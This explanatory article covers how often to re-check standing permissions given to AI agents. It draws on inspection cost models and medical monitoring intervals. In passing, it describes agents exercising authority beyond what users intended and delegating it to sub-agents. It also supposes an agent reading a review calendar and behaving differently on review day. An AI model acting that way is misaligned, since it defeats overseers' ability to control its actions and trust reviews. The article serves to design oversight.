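# How often to re-check standing authorizations given to AI agents

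## What a standing authorization is and why it goes out of date

A standing authorization, or *grant*, is a permission that lets an AI agent take later actions without asking again. An AI agent here is a language model connected by software to tools, so it can send email, edit files, query a database or place an order as well as write text. Asking a person before each action is slow, so people often give permission in advance.

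Suppose that in March a manager allows an assistant agent to email outside suppliers about an office move. The move finishes in May, but nobody remembers to withdraw the permission. By August the company has switched the assistant to a newer model and connected it to the accounts system. When a supplier writes in about an unrelated contract, the assistant replies and attaches a price list. The reply passes every technical check because the assistant's credentials are valid and the permission to email suppliers is still on file. But the manager gave that permission for emails about the office move, when the assistant ran on an older model and could leak much less because it had no access to the accounts system.

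That story could happen without an attacker or a software fault. In their September 2026 review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues call the process "authorization decay", in which authority that was valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work moves on. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, frame the same problem as a question of when an existing grant remains valid. In practice, much of the problem is deciding when to check the grant again, and the time between checks is the *interval*.

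### The forms a grant takes

Most users encounter standing authorizations as saved rules. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts for permission to run a command such as a test suite, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, approval of a shell command is saved in a settings file and applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, while approval to modify files lapses when the session ends.

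Access tokens are less visible. They are strings that software presents to a service in place of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that many online services use for these tokens, defines them as representing "specific scopes and durations of access". It also provides for refresh tokens, which the software can exchange with the authorization server for a new access token when the old one expires. The user need not be present for this exchange. So even if each access token lasts only an hour, the software may still be relying on a permission that nobody has reviewed for a year.

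Companies often authorize an agent by delegating a role to it. In Entra, Microsoft's account management system, an agent can have its own account, and administrators can assign that account group memberships, roles and permissions to call other software. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes two levels of authorization for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a "standing delegation" that sets the agent's identity, the most it may do, how often it runs and a fixed end date. Before each run, the system issues a short-lived permission for that run alone, under the rules in force that day.

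A written policy can also be a grant, such as a company rule that its support agent may refund up to fifty dollars. Its effect depends on where it is written. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt or a project's instruction file shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Likewise, if a manager tells the assistant in May that the office move is over, the assistant has a reason to stop emailing suppliers but still has permission to email them.

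### What changes after someone gives the grant

*Context drift* is change in the agent, its task, its owner or its surroundings after the grant begins. These can change separately.

An agent changes when its operator installs a new model or rewrites its instructions, or when it stores something in memory. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that a user has authorized to find out why a test fails. The agent later saves untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, or swaps a local test routine for one that uses the network. If the authorization lasts for the whole session, the changed agent keeps all of it, even though the user evaluated only the earlier version. Memory and permission can also expire at different times. An agent can lose all record of the office move and still keep the permission that came with it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an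 agent's memory, learned skills and durable authority as different things that persist in different ways.

An agent's task can change while its components stay the same. Zhang and Zhang's example is a coding agent that moves from editing and testing on a local machine to pushing its changes to a shared server, where mistakes are more serious. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for access that remains after the task that justified it has ended.

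The person responsible for an agent can also change. Microsoft's system lets a company name a human sponsor for each agent, and when the sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, this transfer is silent unless the company has set up notifications. The agent keeps its permissions, and the new sponsor may not know that the job exists.

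The tools and data an agent can reach also change, often because of people who have never seen the authorization. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments, or the operator of an outside tool may change what the tool does. The agent can then do more, although nobody has deployed new code. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask the public whether authorization policies can adjust when an agent gets new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources.

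An authorization can go out of date much faster than in the office move example. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, considers a trading agent that its owners have evaluated under assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. A severe disruption can break those assumptions with no change to the model, strategy, tools or credentials. In a second example, a system authorizes an order and queues it, then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence before the order goes out. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved will still submit the order, even though its authorization went out of date while it waited.

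Zhang and Zhang note that not every change matters. A model upgrade, for example, may change neither what the task needs nor what the agent can do. They also list two kinds of change that are easy to overlook. An agent may hand part of its work to a new sub-agent, which then uses authority the user never meant to give it. Or the sandbox, log or approval rule that made the grant safe may have weakened. Their paper presents a formal model, and they say it does not measure how often authorization drifts or how much harm this does.

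### Four ways to re-check

A *re-check* is any new test, by a person or a machine, of whether a grant should continue. There are four main ways to arrange one, and real systems combine them.

*Expiry* is the automatic end of a grant at a set time or when its task ends. Nobody tests the grant when it expires; the test comes when someone asks for the permission again. Expiry makes forgetting safe, because a forgotten grant ends by itself. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a time limit doesn't track the work. A token can still be valid after the task is over, or it can run out halfway through and force a new authorization from someone who no longer has the original purpose in mind.

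*Recertification* is a scheduled re-check in which the holder keeps the grant only if someone renews it. Microsoft's procedure for agents combines recertification with expiry. As an agent's access nears its end date, the sponsor receives a notice and can request an extension if policy permits. That request can start a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. In the office-move case, a three-month term would have ended the assistant's permission in June, unless the manager had renewed it out of habit.

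An *event trigger* is a change, such as a new model, tool or owner, that causes an immediate re-check. Surapani and colleagues list events after which an agent's credentials should be withdrawn, including the end of the task, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls. Choosing which events to list is difficult. Zhang and Zhang compare two simple designs. One ties the grant to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state, so that changing a single byte cancels it. This catches every change in that state but also rejects many harmless ones. The other ties the grant to the agent's list of tools, so it misses changes in task, memory, delegation and safeguards. They propose instead that each grant specify in advance the kinds of change it can survive, and set a ceiling on the agent's effects that only a new grant from the user can raise. Even this works only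 for changes that the system can observe, so a project that ends without anyone closing a ticket would not trigger a re-check.

The last way is a *check before each action*, which is the shortest possible interval. If a person does the checking, they are interrupted before every action. A machine can do it with little overhead. In Shajari's design, every authorization carries a version number that goes up whenever the agent's current authority changes, so the system refuses a trading order approved under version 41 once version 42 is in force. But a machine can test only what someone has written into its rules or connected to its inputs. A machine that checked the assistant's August email against the rule about suppliers would have let it through, because the rule itself was out of date.

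Re-checking an authorization helps little if nobody acts on a bad result. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers agents acting inside a user's online accounts, treats a delegation as valid only while the user continues to authorize it. It requires that withdrawing authorization cancel active credentials and stop any automated actions still waiting to run. By that standard, a re-check is incomplete if it removes a rule but leaves the actions already queued.

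### Errors, and what to count

A re-check can miss a problem, leaving a stale grant in force, or raise a *false alarm*, flagging a grant when nothing is wrong. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real problems it catches. Zhang and Zhang propose that a first experiment on agents should count the actions that escape the original limits after a change (misses) and the harmless changes that suspend a grant (false alarms). They would also count how often users have to authorize again.

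In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 grants have gone stale, and a re-check catches 90 percent of stale grants but also flags 5 percent of sound ones. It finds 18 stale grants, misses 2, and wrongly flags 49 sound ones, so nearly three in four flags are false alarms. If the same re-check runs every month on a grant that stays sound, and its errors are independent from month to month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 percent. Checking more often catches stale grants sooner but also gives sound grants more chances to be flagged by mistake.

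"More often" also needs a unit. Days are the usual one, and they suit changes that follow the calendar, such as staff turnover and the end of projects, but they are a poor measure of the agent's own activity. An agent that takes four actions a day will take 120 between monthly re-checks, and one that takes four thousand a day will take 120,000. Zhang and Zhang therefore limit the life of a grant by the number of protected actions, meaning those with effects that the system controls, though they note that a deployment could set a time limit as well. Another unit is the token, here meaning a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. Counting tokens makes sense if the concern is how much new text has come between the agent and its original instructions. The interval can also be set by events, in which case there might be no re-checks in a year or three in an afternoon.

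Whatever unit it is measured in, the interval can be too long or too short. Surapani and colleagues write that too little reauthorization lets stale authority stand, while too much "breeds fatigue and broad 'remember my approval' grants". If people tire of requests and start approving without reading, or save a broad permission to make the requests stop, frequent re-checks produce more of the grants that need re-checking. Checking so often that false alarms, cost and inattention outweigh what the re-checks catch is known as over-monitoring. Surapani and colleagues say that the defenses need calibrating, but leave how to do so as an open question.

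Medicine has worked on a similar question for much longer. A doctor treating high blood pressure has to decide when to measure it again, knowing that the condition changes slowly and that two readings on the same morning can differ. Medical researchers have repeated measurements from large numbers of patients, as well as trials that randomly assign people to more or less frequent checks. The comparison is weaker when an agent changes abruptly, for example when its model is replaced overnight. Medical evidence should therefore apply best to gradual drift, where no single event shows that the authorization no longer fits.

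## Mathematical models of when to inspect

Engineers who maintain equipment face the same problem as the doctor, and they use a formula to solve it. A standby generator, the example in Nakagawa (1980), can fail in March without anyone noticing until somebody tests it or the power goes out. A stale grant can go unnoticed in the same way, since the assistant's permission to email suppliers looked the same in August as it had in March. Frequent tests shorten the time that a fault goes unnoticed, but every test has a cost. The formula finds the interval that minimizes the total cost of tests and unnoticed faults.

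### The basic model

Suppose someone re-checks a grant every T days. Each re-check costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. A re-check of a good grant has probability f of wrongly stopping it, which costs F in interrupted work. The average cost of re-checking a good grant is therefore c + fF per re-check, or (c + fF)/T per day.

The other cost is the harm that a bad grant does before someone catches it. Grants go bad at a rate of λ per day, and a bad one does harm worth h per day. A grant can go bad at any point between two re-checks, so on average the next re-check is T/2 days away. If re-checks caught everything, T/2 would be the average delay before detection. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook on inspection and repair, bases its cost of periodic checking on the same quantity, the average time between a failure and its detection.

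But a re-check catches only a share s of bad grants, its sensitivity. Catching one takes 1/s re-checks on average, and each re-check after the first adds another T days. The average delay is then T/2 + (1/s − 1)T, which simplifies to T(1/s − 1/2). Multiplying by λ and h gives the harm per day, and the total is:

cost per day ≈ (c + fF)/T + λhT(1/s − 1/2)

As T grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows in proportion. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the best interval:

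T* = √[(c + fF) / (λh(1/s − 1/2))]

In an invented example, a re-check costs $5 and wrongly stops a good grant 2 percent of the time, and each wrong stop costs $100. A grant has a 1 percent chance of going bad each day, a bad grant does $50 of harm a day, and a re-check catches 80 percent of bad grants. Then c + fF is $7, λh is $0.50, and 1/s − 1/2 is 0.75. The best interval is √(7/0.375), or 4.3 days, and the cost is about $3.24 a day, half from re-checks and half from harm.

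If a bad grant does $0.50 of harm a day, the best interval is 43 days. That is only 10 times longer, even though the harm is 100 times smaller, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the daily harm.

The square root also affects whether to set the interval in days or in actions. Suppose one agent takes four actions a day and another takes four thousand, both are equally likely to go bad on a given day, and harm is proportional to the number of actions. The busier agent takes 1,000 times as many actions but needs re-checks only about 32 times as often. If re-checking every 30 days, or 120 actions, suits the slower agent, then the busier agent would be re-checked too rarely at 30 days and too often at 120 actions.

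λ is the hardest number to estimate, but the total cost is fairly flat near its minimum. Re-checking twice as often as the best interval, or half as often, raises the cost by 25 percent, to $4.05 a day. An estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four therefore raises the cost by no more than 25 percent. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 makes the cost five times the minimum.

The formula is an approximation because it ignores the fact that a grant that has already gone bad cannot go bad again. The error is small when λT is small. If someone replaces every bad grant with a sound one as soon as they catch it, an exact solution changes the 4.3 days to 4.4 and the 43 days to about 58.

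Harm can be as hard to price as λ is to measure. For the generator, Nakagawa limited the chance that it has already failed when the power goes out, and tested no more often than that limit requires. A grant is bad for about λT(1/s − 1/2) of the time, which is 3.2 percent in the example. Lowering that to 1 percent would require a re-check every 1.3 days. This version has no square root, so halving the limit halves the interval. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) applies a limit of this kind to AI decisions. It keeps the share of errors that escape audit below a threshold set by the user, and picks which decisions to audit by a confidence score instead of by the calendar.

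### When a grant should simply expire

Some grants are too short to be worth re-checking. Suppose a grant ends by itself after L days, and its owner is considering one re-check on day x. The re-check helps only if the grant goes bad before day x, which has a chance of about λx, and if the reviewer then catches it. In that case it prevents harm for the remaining L − x days. The expected saving is sλhx(L − x). This is largest halfway through, where it equals sλhL²/4, and it exceeds the cost of the re-check only if:

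L > 2√[(c + fF)/(sλh)]

With the figures above, the threshold is 8.4 days, so a grant for a five-day job should run out without a re-check, while a grant for a month needs re-checks. If the harm is $0.50 a day, the threshold is 84 days, and a three-month permission for the office move would barely justify one re-check.

This assumes that the work ends when the grant does. If the user has to renew the grant to carry on, the renewal is itself a re-check, and the first formula applies. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections*, a letter in *Operations Research*, gives a similar rule for machines, using the penalty costs and the chance of detecting a failure to decide whether inspection is worthwhile at all.

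### When frequent re-checks become careless

So far s has been fixed, but it may fall as re-checks become more frequent, because people who receive many requests tend to read them less carefully. Suppose daily re-checks lower s from 0.8 to 0.2. The table compares daily re-checks with other schedules, using the same invented figures.

| Schedule | Share of bad grants caught | Re-checks, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
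|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4.3 days | 80% | $1.62 | $1.62 | $3.24 |
| Every 8.6 days | 80% | $0.81 | $3.24 | $4.05 |
| Daily | 80% | $7.00 | $0.38 | $7.38 |
| Daily | 20% | $7.00 | $2.25 | $9.25 |

Careless daily re-checks cost nearly three times as much as careful re-checks every 4.3 days. They also let through more harm if their sensitivity is below about 27 percent.

A company that measured a sensitivity of 20 percent and put it into the formula would get a best interval of 1.8 days, because the formula gives a shorter interval when re-checks are less sensitive. If the reviewers are missing things because they're tired, re-checking more often makes the problem worse. The company would need to know how the sensitivity s changes with the interval T, and then find the lowest total cost along that curve.

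### Where the formula came from

Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan developed the standard inspection model in the early 1960s. Equipment fails at a random time, only an inspection can reveal the failure, and the owner pays a fixed amount for each inspection plus a daily cost while a failure goes undetected. Inspections can fall on any dates, evenly spaced or not. If the equipment fails between the third and fourth inspections, the owner pays for four inspections and for the time from the failure to the fourth. The best schedule has the lowest average cost over all possible failure times.

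The engineer had to find this schedule by trial and error, guessing the first date, calculating the others from it, and guessing again if the gaps came out wrong. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplified the problem by treating inspections as a density, a number per unit of time. It also gave a worst-case schedule for an owner who does not know the probability of failure. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, developed the density method further and allowed for inspections that miss failures. Their result becomes the formula for T* above if the failure rate is constant, inspections take no time, and false alarms cost nothing.

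Kaio and Osaki also compared three simpler methods with the optimal schedule. For a component that wears out, with an average life of 200 time units, the optimal first inspection comes at 123 units, the second 77 units later and the third 70 units after that, and the gaps keep shrinking as the component ages. The simpler methods gave somewhat different inspection times, but each cost less than half a percent more than the optimum, and Kaio and Osaki advise using whichever is most convenient.

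They found another reason for uneven gaps. When inspections can miss a failure, the first inspection should come later than an even schedule would put it, because new equipment is certainly working, whereas equipment that has just passed an imperfect inspection may already have failed. The difference can be small: in one of their examples, where inspections miss 10 percent of failures and raise no false alarms, the best schedule has a first gap of 15.1 time units and later gaps of 13.4, while the simple formula gives 14.3.

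### Where the formula fails

In the formula, harm grows with each day a bad authorization stays in place. That suits an assistant that leaks a little information with each email, but not an agent that deletes a customer database once. A re-check the next morning would find the bad authorization too late to prevent the deletion.

Engineers handle sudden failures with a delay-time model, in which equipment first becomes defective and fails some time later. An inspection is useful only if it falls within that delay. In the main example in *Delay-time modelling of a critical system subject to random inspections* (Scarf, Cavalcante and Lopes), a defect appears after about nine time units on average and causes a failure two units later. A failure costs five times as much as a planned replacement. The cheapest schedule is to inspect every 0.725 units, and about 16 percent of defects still end in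 failure. If an agent can delete a database as soon as its authorization stops being appropriate, the delay is close to zero and no inspection interval is short enough. Only a check before the deletion can prevent it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues modeled when people should check an agent's work in *When Should Users Check?* (2025). They suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

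The formula also assumes that λ stays the same as a grant ages. Some evidence from agents' work, though not from their permissions, goes against this. Ord had proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, but abandoned this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of test results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had shown that the failure rate fell as tasks went on for every model. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), which followed agents through a series of tasks, found a much smaller change. Agents gave wrong or missing answers in 31 percent of their first ten tasks and 29 percent of later ones, even though they checked less often as they went on.

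A group's failure rate can fall over time even if no single agent becomes safer with age. If some agents are fragile and others robust, the fragile ones fail early and the survivors fail less often on average. Whatever the cause, a falling rate changes the schedule less than proportionally, because the frequency of checks should follow the square root of the failure rate. If authorizations decayed along the curve that Ord describes, the gap between re-checks would need to double only when a grant was 32 times as old.

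A sudden jump in λ matters more. When the office move finishes in May, the chance that the assistant's permission no longer fits rises from low to nearly certain within a week. A re-check triggered by the end of the project would handle this better than any change to the interval.

Grants can also go bad together. If a company switches twenty agents to a new model overnight, all twenty may need different permissions the next day. The formula still gives the right average cost for each grant, provided that the harms simply add up, but it doesn't account for the fact that finding one bad grant is a reason to re-check the other nineteen at once. Staggering the dates helps because a reviewer finds the first bad grant sooner. With twenty grants on evenly staggered 4.3-day schedules, someone re-checks one of them about every five hours and finds the first bad one after about four hours on average.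 If all twenty re-checks fall on the same morning, the average wait is about two days.

*A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) applies a similar idea to equipment with several kinds of damage at once. The time until the next inspection depends on how many kinds of damage are found and how severe they are, with a minimum of 1,000 hours.

The term 1/s assumes that each re-check has an independent chance s of catching a fault, but misses can also be related. An automated check that tests the assistant's emails against an outdated rule will approve them every time, so s is zero for that fault and shortening the interval does not help. The formula also treats every grant as either good or bad, so it cannot represent a gradual change that is hard to tell from noise.

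### Checks within a single task

Zhou and colleagues measure the interval between checks in steps instead of days. They first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as planning a trip or filling a shopping cart. When a result looked wrong, most people looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. The penalty for a late check is therefore the time spent searching and redoing, which grows with the number of steps since the last check.

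The model takes as inputs the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to confirm, search and redo. It works backward from the end of the task to find when checking minimizes the user's expected time. In one five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70 percent of the time and the later ones 85 to 90 percent. A user who has just confirmed step 2 should check again after step 3, then let steps 4 and 5 run without a check between them.

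Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5 percent), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early mistakes, for which the checks saved about 29 percent of the time. For late mistakes, they made people about 4.5 percent slower. The experiment is good evidence that some intermediate checks are better than none when agents often make mistakes, as these did on 7 to 12.5 percent of steps. But it did not compare different intervals, and participants checked whether the work was correct, not whether the agent should still have permission to do it.

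*The Critical Horizon* (2026) reaches a related result about tracing a bad outcome to the step that caused it. Evidence about a step fades as more steps follow. If it fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks are best, because the longest gap between checks determines how hard the tracing is. If it fades faster in some stages, the checks should be closer together there.

### Fixed dates or random ones

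Fixed dates are better than random ones when nobody changes their behavior because of the schedule. Random re-checks sometimes fall close together, which wastes one of them, and sometimes leave long gaps. In the basic model, re-checks that are equally likely at any moment take T/s days on average to catch a bad grant, compared with T(1/s − 1/2) days for evenly spaced ones. With the same invented figures, the best random schedule averages one re-check every 3.3 days and costs $4.18 a day, 29 percent more than the best fixed schedule.

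Scarf and colleagues found the same thing with sudden failures. Random inspection at the same average frequency cost 18 percent more than periodic inspection in their main example, and up to 57 percent more when the delay between defect and failure was predictable. But random inspection was 6 percent cheaper in the main example if the random inspections themselves cost nothing because the equipment had stopped anyway. For agents, this might apply to a re-check done when the owner has already opened the permission settings for another reason.

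The timing of inspections can affect behavior when the inspected party knows the schedule. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that inspects a firm. The firm can work to keep its quality high, but the work is costly and the regulator sees the quality only at an inspection. Quality changes over time, so the effect of work done long before an inspection may have worn off by then. If inspections fall on the same date each year, the firm has little reason to work on quality in the weeks after one and a strong reason to do so just before the next.

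The regulator could fix this by making the fixed dates so frequent that effort is worthwhile for the firm even on the day after an inspection. But the firm would then have more incentive than it needs for the rest of the cycle, and the regulator would be paying for more inspections than necessary. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive just strong enough all the time. With values from one of Varas and colleagues' illustrations, a fixed schedule needs an inspection at least every 1.4 time units to keep the firm working, while random inspections can be 3.2 units apart on average.

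In their model, fixed dates are best if the firm needs no incentive and the regulator only wants to know the quality. If the regulator inspects only to keep the firm working, inspections should be random with a constant rate. When both matter, the best schedule is either a fixed date or a quiet period after each inspection, followed by a chance of inspection when the period ends and random inspections after that. Cheap inspections favor fixed dates, because the regulator would inspect often enough for its own information to keep the firm working. Higher inspection or effort costs favor random inspections.

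A company with a thousand grants could run the mixed schedule with two lists. Each grant would stay on the first list for a set time after a check. The company would then re-check some of these grants and move the rest to the second list, from which it would randomly pick grants to re-check.

Whether an agent's grant needs random re-check dates depends on who would react to a known date. A software agent that doesn't know the schedule can't prepare, so fixed dates suit it. The manager who owns the agent may well prepare, for example by removing unused permissions the day before a review and restoring them afterward. An agent that can read the review calendar could also behave differently on the day. In the basic model, random dates become worthwhile if such preparation would cut the sensitivity of fixed re-checks from 80 percent to below 57 percent.

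Random audit dates help only if the party under audit doesn't know them in advance. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026), a set of simulated audits, includes a schedule that places four audits at random among twelve rounds. In its main comparison, the party under audit can see the dates in advance, so the audits are not a surprise, but a separate test hides the dates.

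Other economic models give different answers because they change what the inspected party can do. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the party can report its own lapses, and fixed periodic inspections then achieve the most compliance. Inspections stop while the party is reporting a problem, since there is nothing left to discover. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), bad news ends the relationship, and random checks are best but should become less frequent the longer no bad news arrives. By that reasoning, a company could re-check a new agent at short random intervals and lengthen them while the agent's record stayed clean, provided that the checks could reveal bad news.

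## Medical studies of noise in repeated measurements

Blood pressure varies along a scale, whereas the inspection formula treats a grant as either good or bad. A doctor who sees a higher reading than last time has to decide whether the patient has changed (the signal) or the difference is chance (the noise). Medical statisticians can estimate how long to wait before a new reading reflects real change more than chance. They call this wait the *minimal informative interval*.

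### The method

Researchers start with repeated readings from many patients on stable treatment and fit a straight line to each patient's readings. Some lines slope up, others slope down, and many are nearly flat. The spread of these slopes is the signal, because it measures how differently patients really change. The scatter of the readings around each line is the noise.

Both are standard deviations. In a normal distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the slopes, in units per month, and σ_w is that of the scatter, then after t months:

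signal variance = σ_b² × t²

noise variance = σ_w²

*Diabetes screening intervals based on risk stratification* (Ohde, McFadden and colleagues, 2016) defines the minimal informative interval as the time it takes for the signal to exceed the noise. The noise, σ_w, stays the same however long the doctor waits between tests, while the signal grows as patients' true values diverge at a rate of σ_b. The signal is therefore larger than the noise once the time between tests, t, exceeds σ_w/σ_b.

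*How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?* (Rose, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) fits such a model to home readings from 232 patients in one British trial and 582 in another. In the larger group, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by an average of 0.2 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) a month. The slopes had a standard deviation of 0.7 mmHg a month, and the scatter was 5.1 mmHg. Dividing 5.1 by 0.7 gives an interval of about 7 months. The smaller group's figures, 4.7 and 0.6, give about 8 months.

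Rose and colleagues used the model to estimate how likely it is that a patient with a reading at or above 135 mmHg, the British treatment threshold for home readings, also has a true pressure at or above it. The table gives their results for a patient whose true pressure starts at 130.

| Time since last check | Chance of a raised reading | Truly raised | Falsely raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
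| 6 months | 18.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| 12 months | 25.6% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

At 3 months, nearly every raised reading is a false alarm. At 6 months, false alarms outnumber true ones by 3 to 1, and at 12 months, true alarms outnumber false ones by about 2 to 1.

A reader can roughly reproduce the 3-month figure by hand. With an average fall of 0.2 mmHg a month, the expected pressure is 129.4. The standard deviation is 3 × 0.7, or 2.1, for three months of drift and 5.1 for the noise. Because the two are independent, their squares add, and the total standard deviation is √(2.1² + 5.1²), or 5.5. The threshold is 5.6 mmHg above the expected pressure, about one standard deviation, and 15.5 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. For the patient's true pressure to reach 135, drift alone would have to raise it 5.6 mmHg above the expected value, which is 2.7 times the drift's standard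 deviation and happens less than half a percent of the time.

Even at the minimal informative interval of 7 months, when signal and noise are equal, the same arithmetic gives nearly two false alarms for every true one. A patient who starts at 130 mmHg will gain 5 mmHg by then only if their blood pressure is rising unusually fast, but noise alone often adds that much to a reading.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. A patient whose true pressure stays at 130 has about a 16 percent chance of a raised reading at each check. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 51 percent with quarterly checks and 88 percent with monthly ones.

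### Earlier work on cholesterol and clinic readings

Rose and colleagues built on two earlier analyses of drug trials. *Monitoring Cholesterol Levels* (Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues, 2008) analyzed a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug with 9,014 patients. Before treatment began, some of the patients gave two blood samples four weeks apart. True cholesterol levels change little in that time, so the differences between the samples gave a direct estimate of the noise, which was 0.40 mmol/L, or 7 percent of the average level. Real differences between patients took three to four years to grow that large.

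For a patient who started 0.5 mmol/L below the limit, a check after one year produced 16 false alarms for every true one. The ratio fell to 1.6 after three years and about 1 after five. American guidelines at the time suggested checking every four to six months. Glasziou and colleagues concluded that every three to five years might be enough for patients who kept taking the drug.

They also tested the assumption that each patient changes along a straight line by comparing the fitted lines with separate estimates of the signal for each year. The two nearly agreed after five years, but after one year the separate estimate of the signal variance was about six times as large as the straight-line one. A straight line can therefore understate early change and make the interval too long. Glasziou and colleagues used the separate estimates in their calculations, partly because these led to shorter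 intervals.

A year later, Keenan, Hayen and colleagues, in *Long term monitoring in patients receiving treatment to lower blood pressure*, found an even clearer departure from straight-line drift. They followed 1,709 patients who had had a stroke or a temporary interruption of blood flow to the brain. The standard deviation of true change was 3.8 mmHg after 3 months and 11.8 after 33. It would have reached about 42 if it had grown in proportion to time, and 12.6 if it had grown with the square root of time. The closer match to the square root suggests that patients' blood pressure wandered up and down instead of moving steadily in one direction.

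If drift slows in this way, waiting longer brings less and less improvement. Keenan and colleagues put the noise in a clinic measurement at 9.7 mmHg, nearly twice the figure for home readings. For patients starting at 130 mmHg with a threshold of 140, re-checking at six months produced six false alarms for every true one. That ratio fell to one at 21 months, and only to 0.8 at 33 months.

Keenan and colleagues warn that acting on false alarms can create instability. They describe a "ping pong" effect in which doctors who adjusted doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, after each test sometimes pushed patients back and forth between too much and too little. A manager who tightened an agent's permissions after one bad score and loosened them after the next good one could cause similar swings between too little and too much permission.

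The interval also depends on what a new reading is compared with. If the baseline is a single reading, it adds its own noise and doubles the noise variance. This lengthens the interval by a factor of √2, from 7 months to about 10 for Rose and colleagues' patients. The effect matters for anyone who runs one test when granting a permission and measures all later change against it.

### How much the interval varies

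The interval depends on the patient as well as the test. Ohde and colleagues studied HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, in 96,456 healthy Japanese adults. Dai, Asano and colleagues (2020), in *The minimal informative monitoring interval of N-terminal pro-B-type natriuretic peptide*, studied a blood marker of heart failure in 368 patients at a Tokyo hospital. Takahashi and colleagues (2012), also in Japan, followed the blood pressure of 15,055 adults not taking medication for it. *Optimal hypertension screening frequency in adults*, a review by Daguisy, Messaadi and Ollivon (2026), includes the Takahashi study.

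| Measurement | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar, ages 30–44, by weight | 10.5 years (underweight) | 2.4 years (obese) |
| Blood sugar, ages 30–44, by risk of heart disease | 8.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Heart-failure marker, by risk score | 12.2 months | 3.3 months |
| Systolic blood pressure, by starting level | 3 years or more (below 130) | 2 years (130 or above) |

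People are often tested more frequently than these intervals suggest. Most Japanese employees have their blood sugar tested every year, which Ohde and colleagues consider unwarranted in any risk group. Dai and colleagues' patients had the heart-failure test every 2.4 months on average, compared with the study's 7.9-month interval for the whole group. The noise in that test was equivalent to a 61 percent rise, so a result 50 percent higher than the last one could easily be due to chance.

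A group can have a short interval between tests because its members change quickly or because the test is less noisy for them. For the heart-failure marker, the interval was 5.2 months in patients whose hearts pumped relatively well and 12.8 months in the others. Dai and colleagues attribute this gap to lower noise in the first group, but under their formula the lower noise would shorten the interval by only about 15 percent. Most of the gap must therefore come from a wider spread in that group's rates of change.

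Even for blood pressure, the time signal takes to exceed noise varies from about 7 months in Rose and colleagues' patients to 9 to 15 months in Keenan and colleagues' data and three years in Takahashi's whole cohort. The studies measured blood pressure differently and in different kinds of patients, and both affect the result, so none of these figures can serve as an interval for an AI agent. A company would have to measure how much its own test varies when nothing has changed and how far its agents drift apart over time.

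British guidelines recommended kidney function checks ranging from once a year for mild kidney disease to every six weeks for the most severe. Fleming, Perera-Salazar and colleagues (2021), who followed the kidney function of 750 patients for two years in *Frequency of Renal Monitoring*, say that these intervals came from consensus and that the noise in the test was unknown.

The results show how hard it can be to find a signal. The researchers estimated kidney function from two substances in the blood. Over the two years, one estimate rose slightly, possibly by chance, and the other fell. In the main analysis, a patient's starting level predicted whose function would decline faster no better than chance.

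### Making each check more informative

One way to reduce noise is to take several readings at each check and average them. If their errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the noise variance by n and the minimal informative interval by √n, so four readings would halve the interval.

The improvement is smaller when readings share a source of error, such as a stressful week that can raise all of them. Morris, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of experience*, analyzed home readings from the larger of the two trials that Rose and colleagues used. In the first month, single readings within a week had a standard deviation of 11.8 mmHg. If their errors were independent, an average of 14 readings would have a standard deviation of about 3.2. Rose and colleagues' figure of 5.1, which seems to describe a week's average, is larger.

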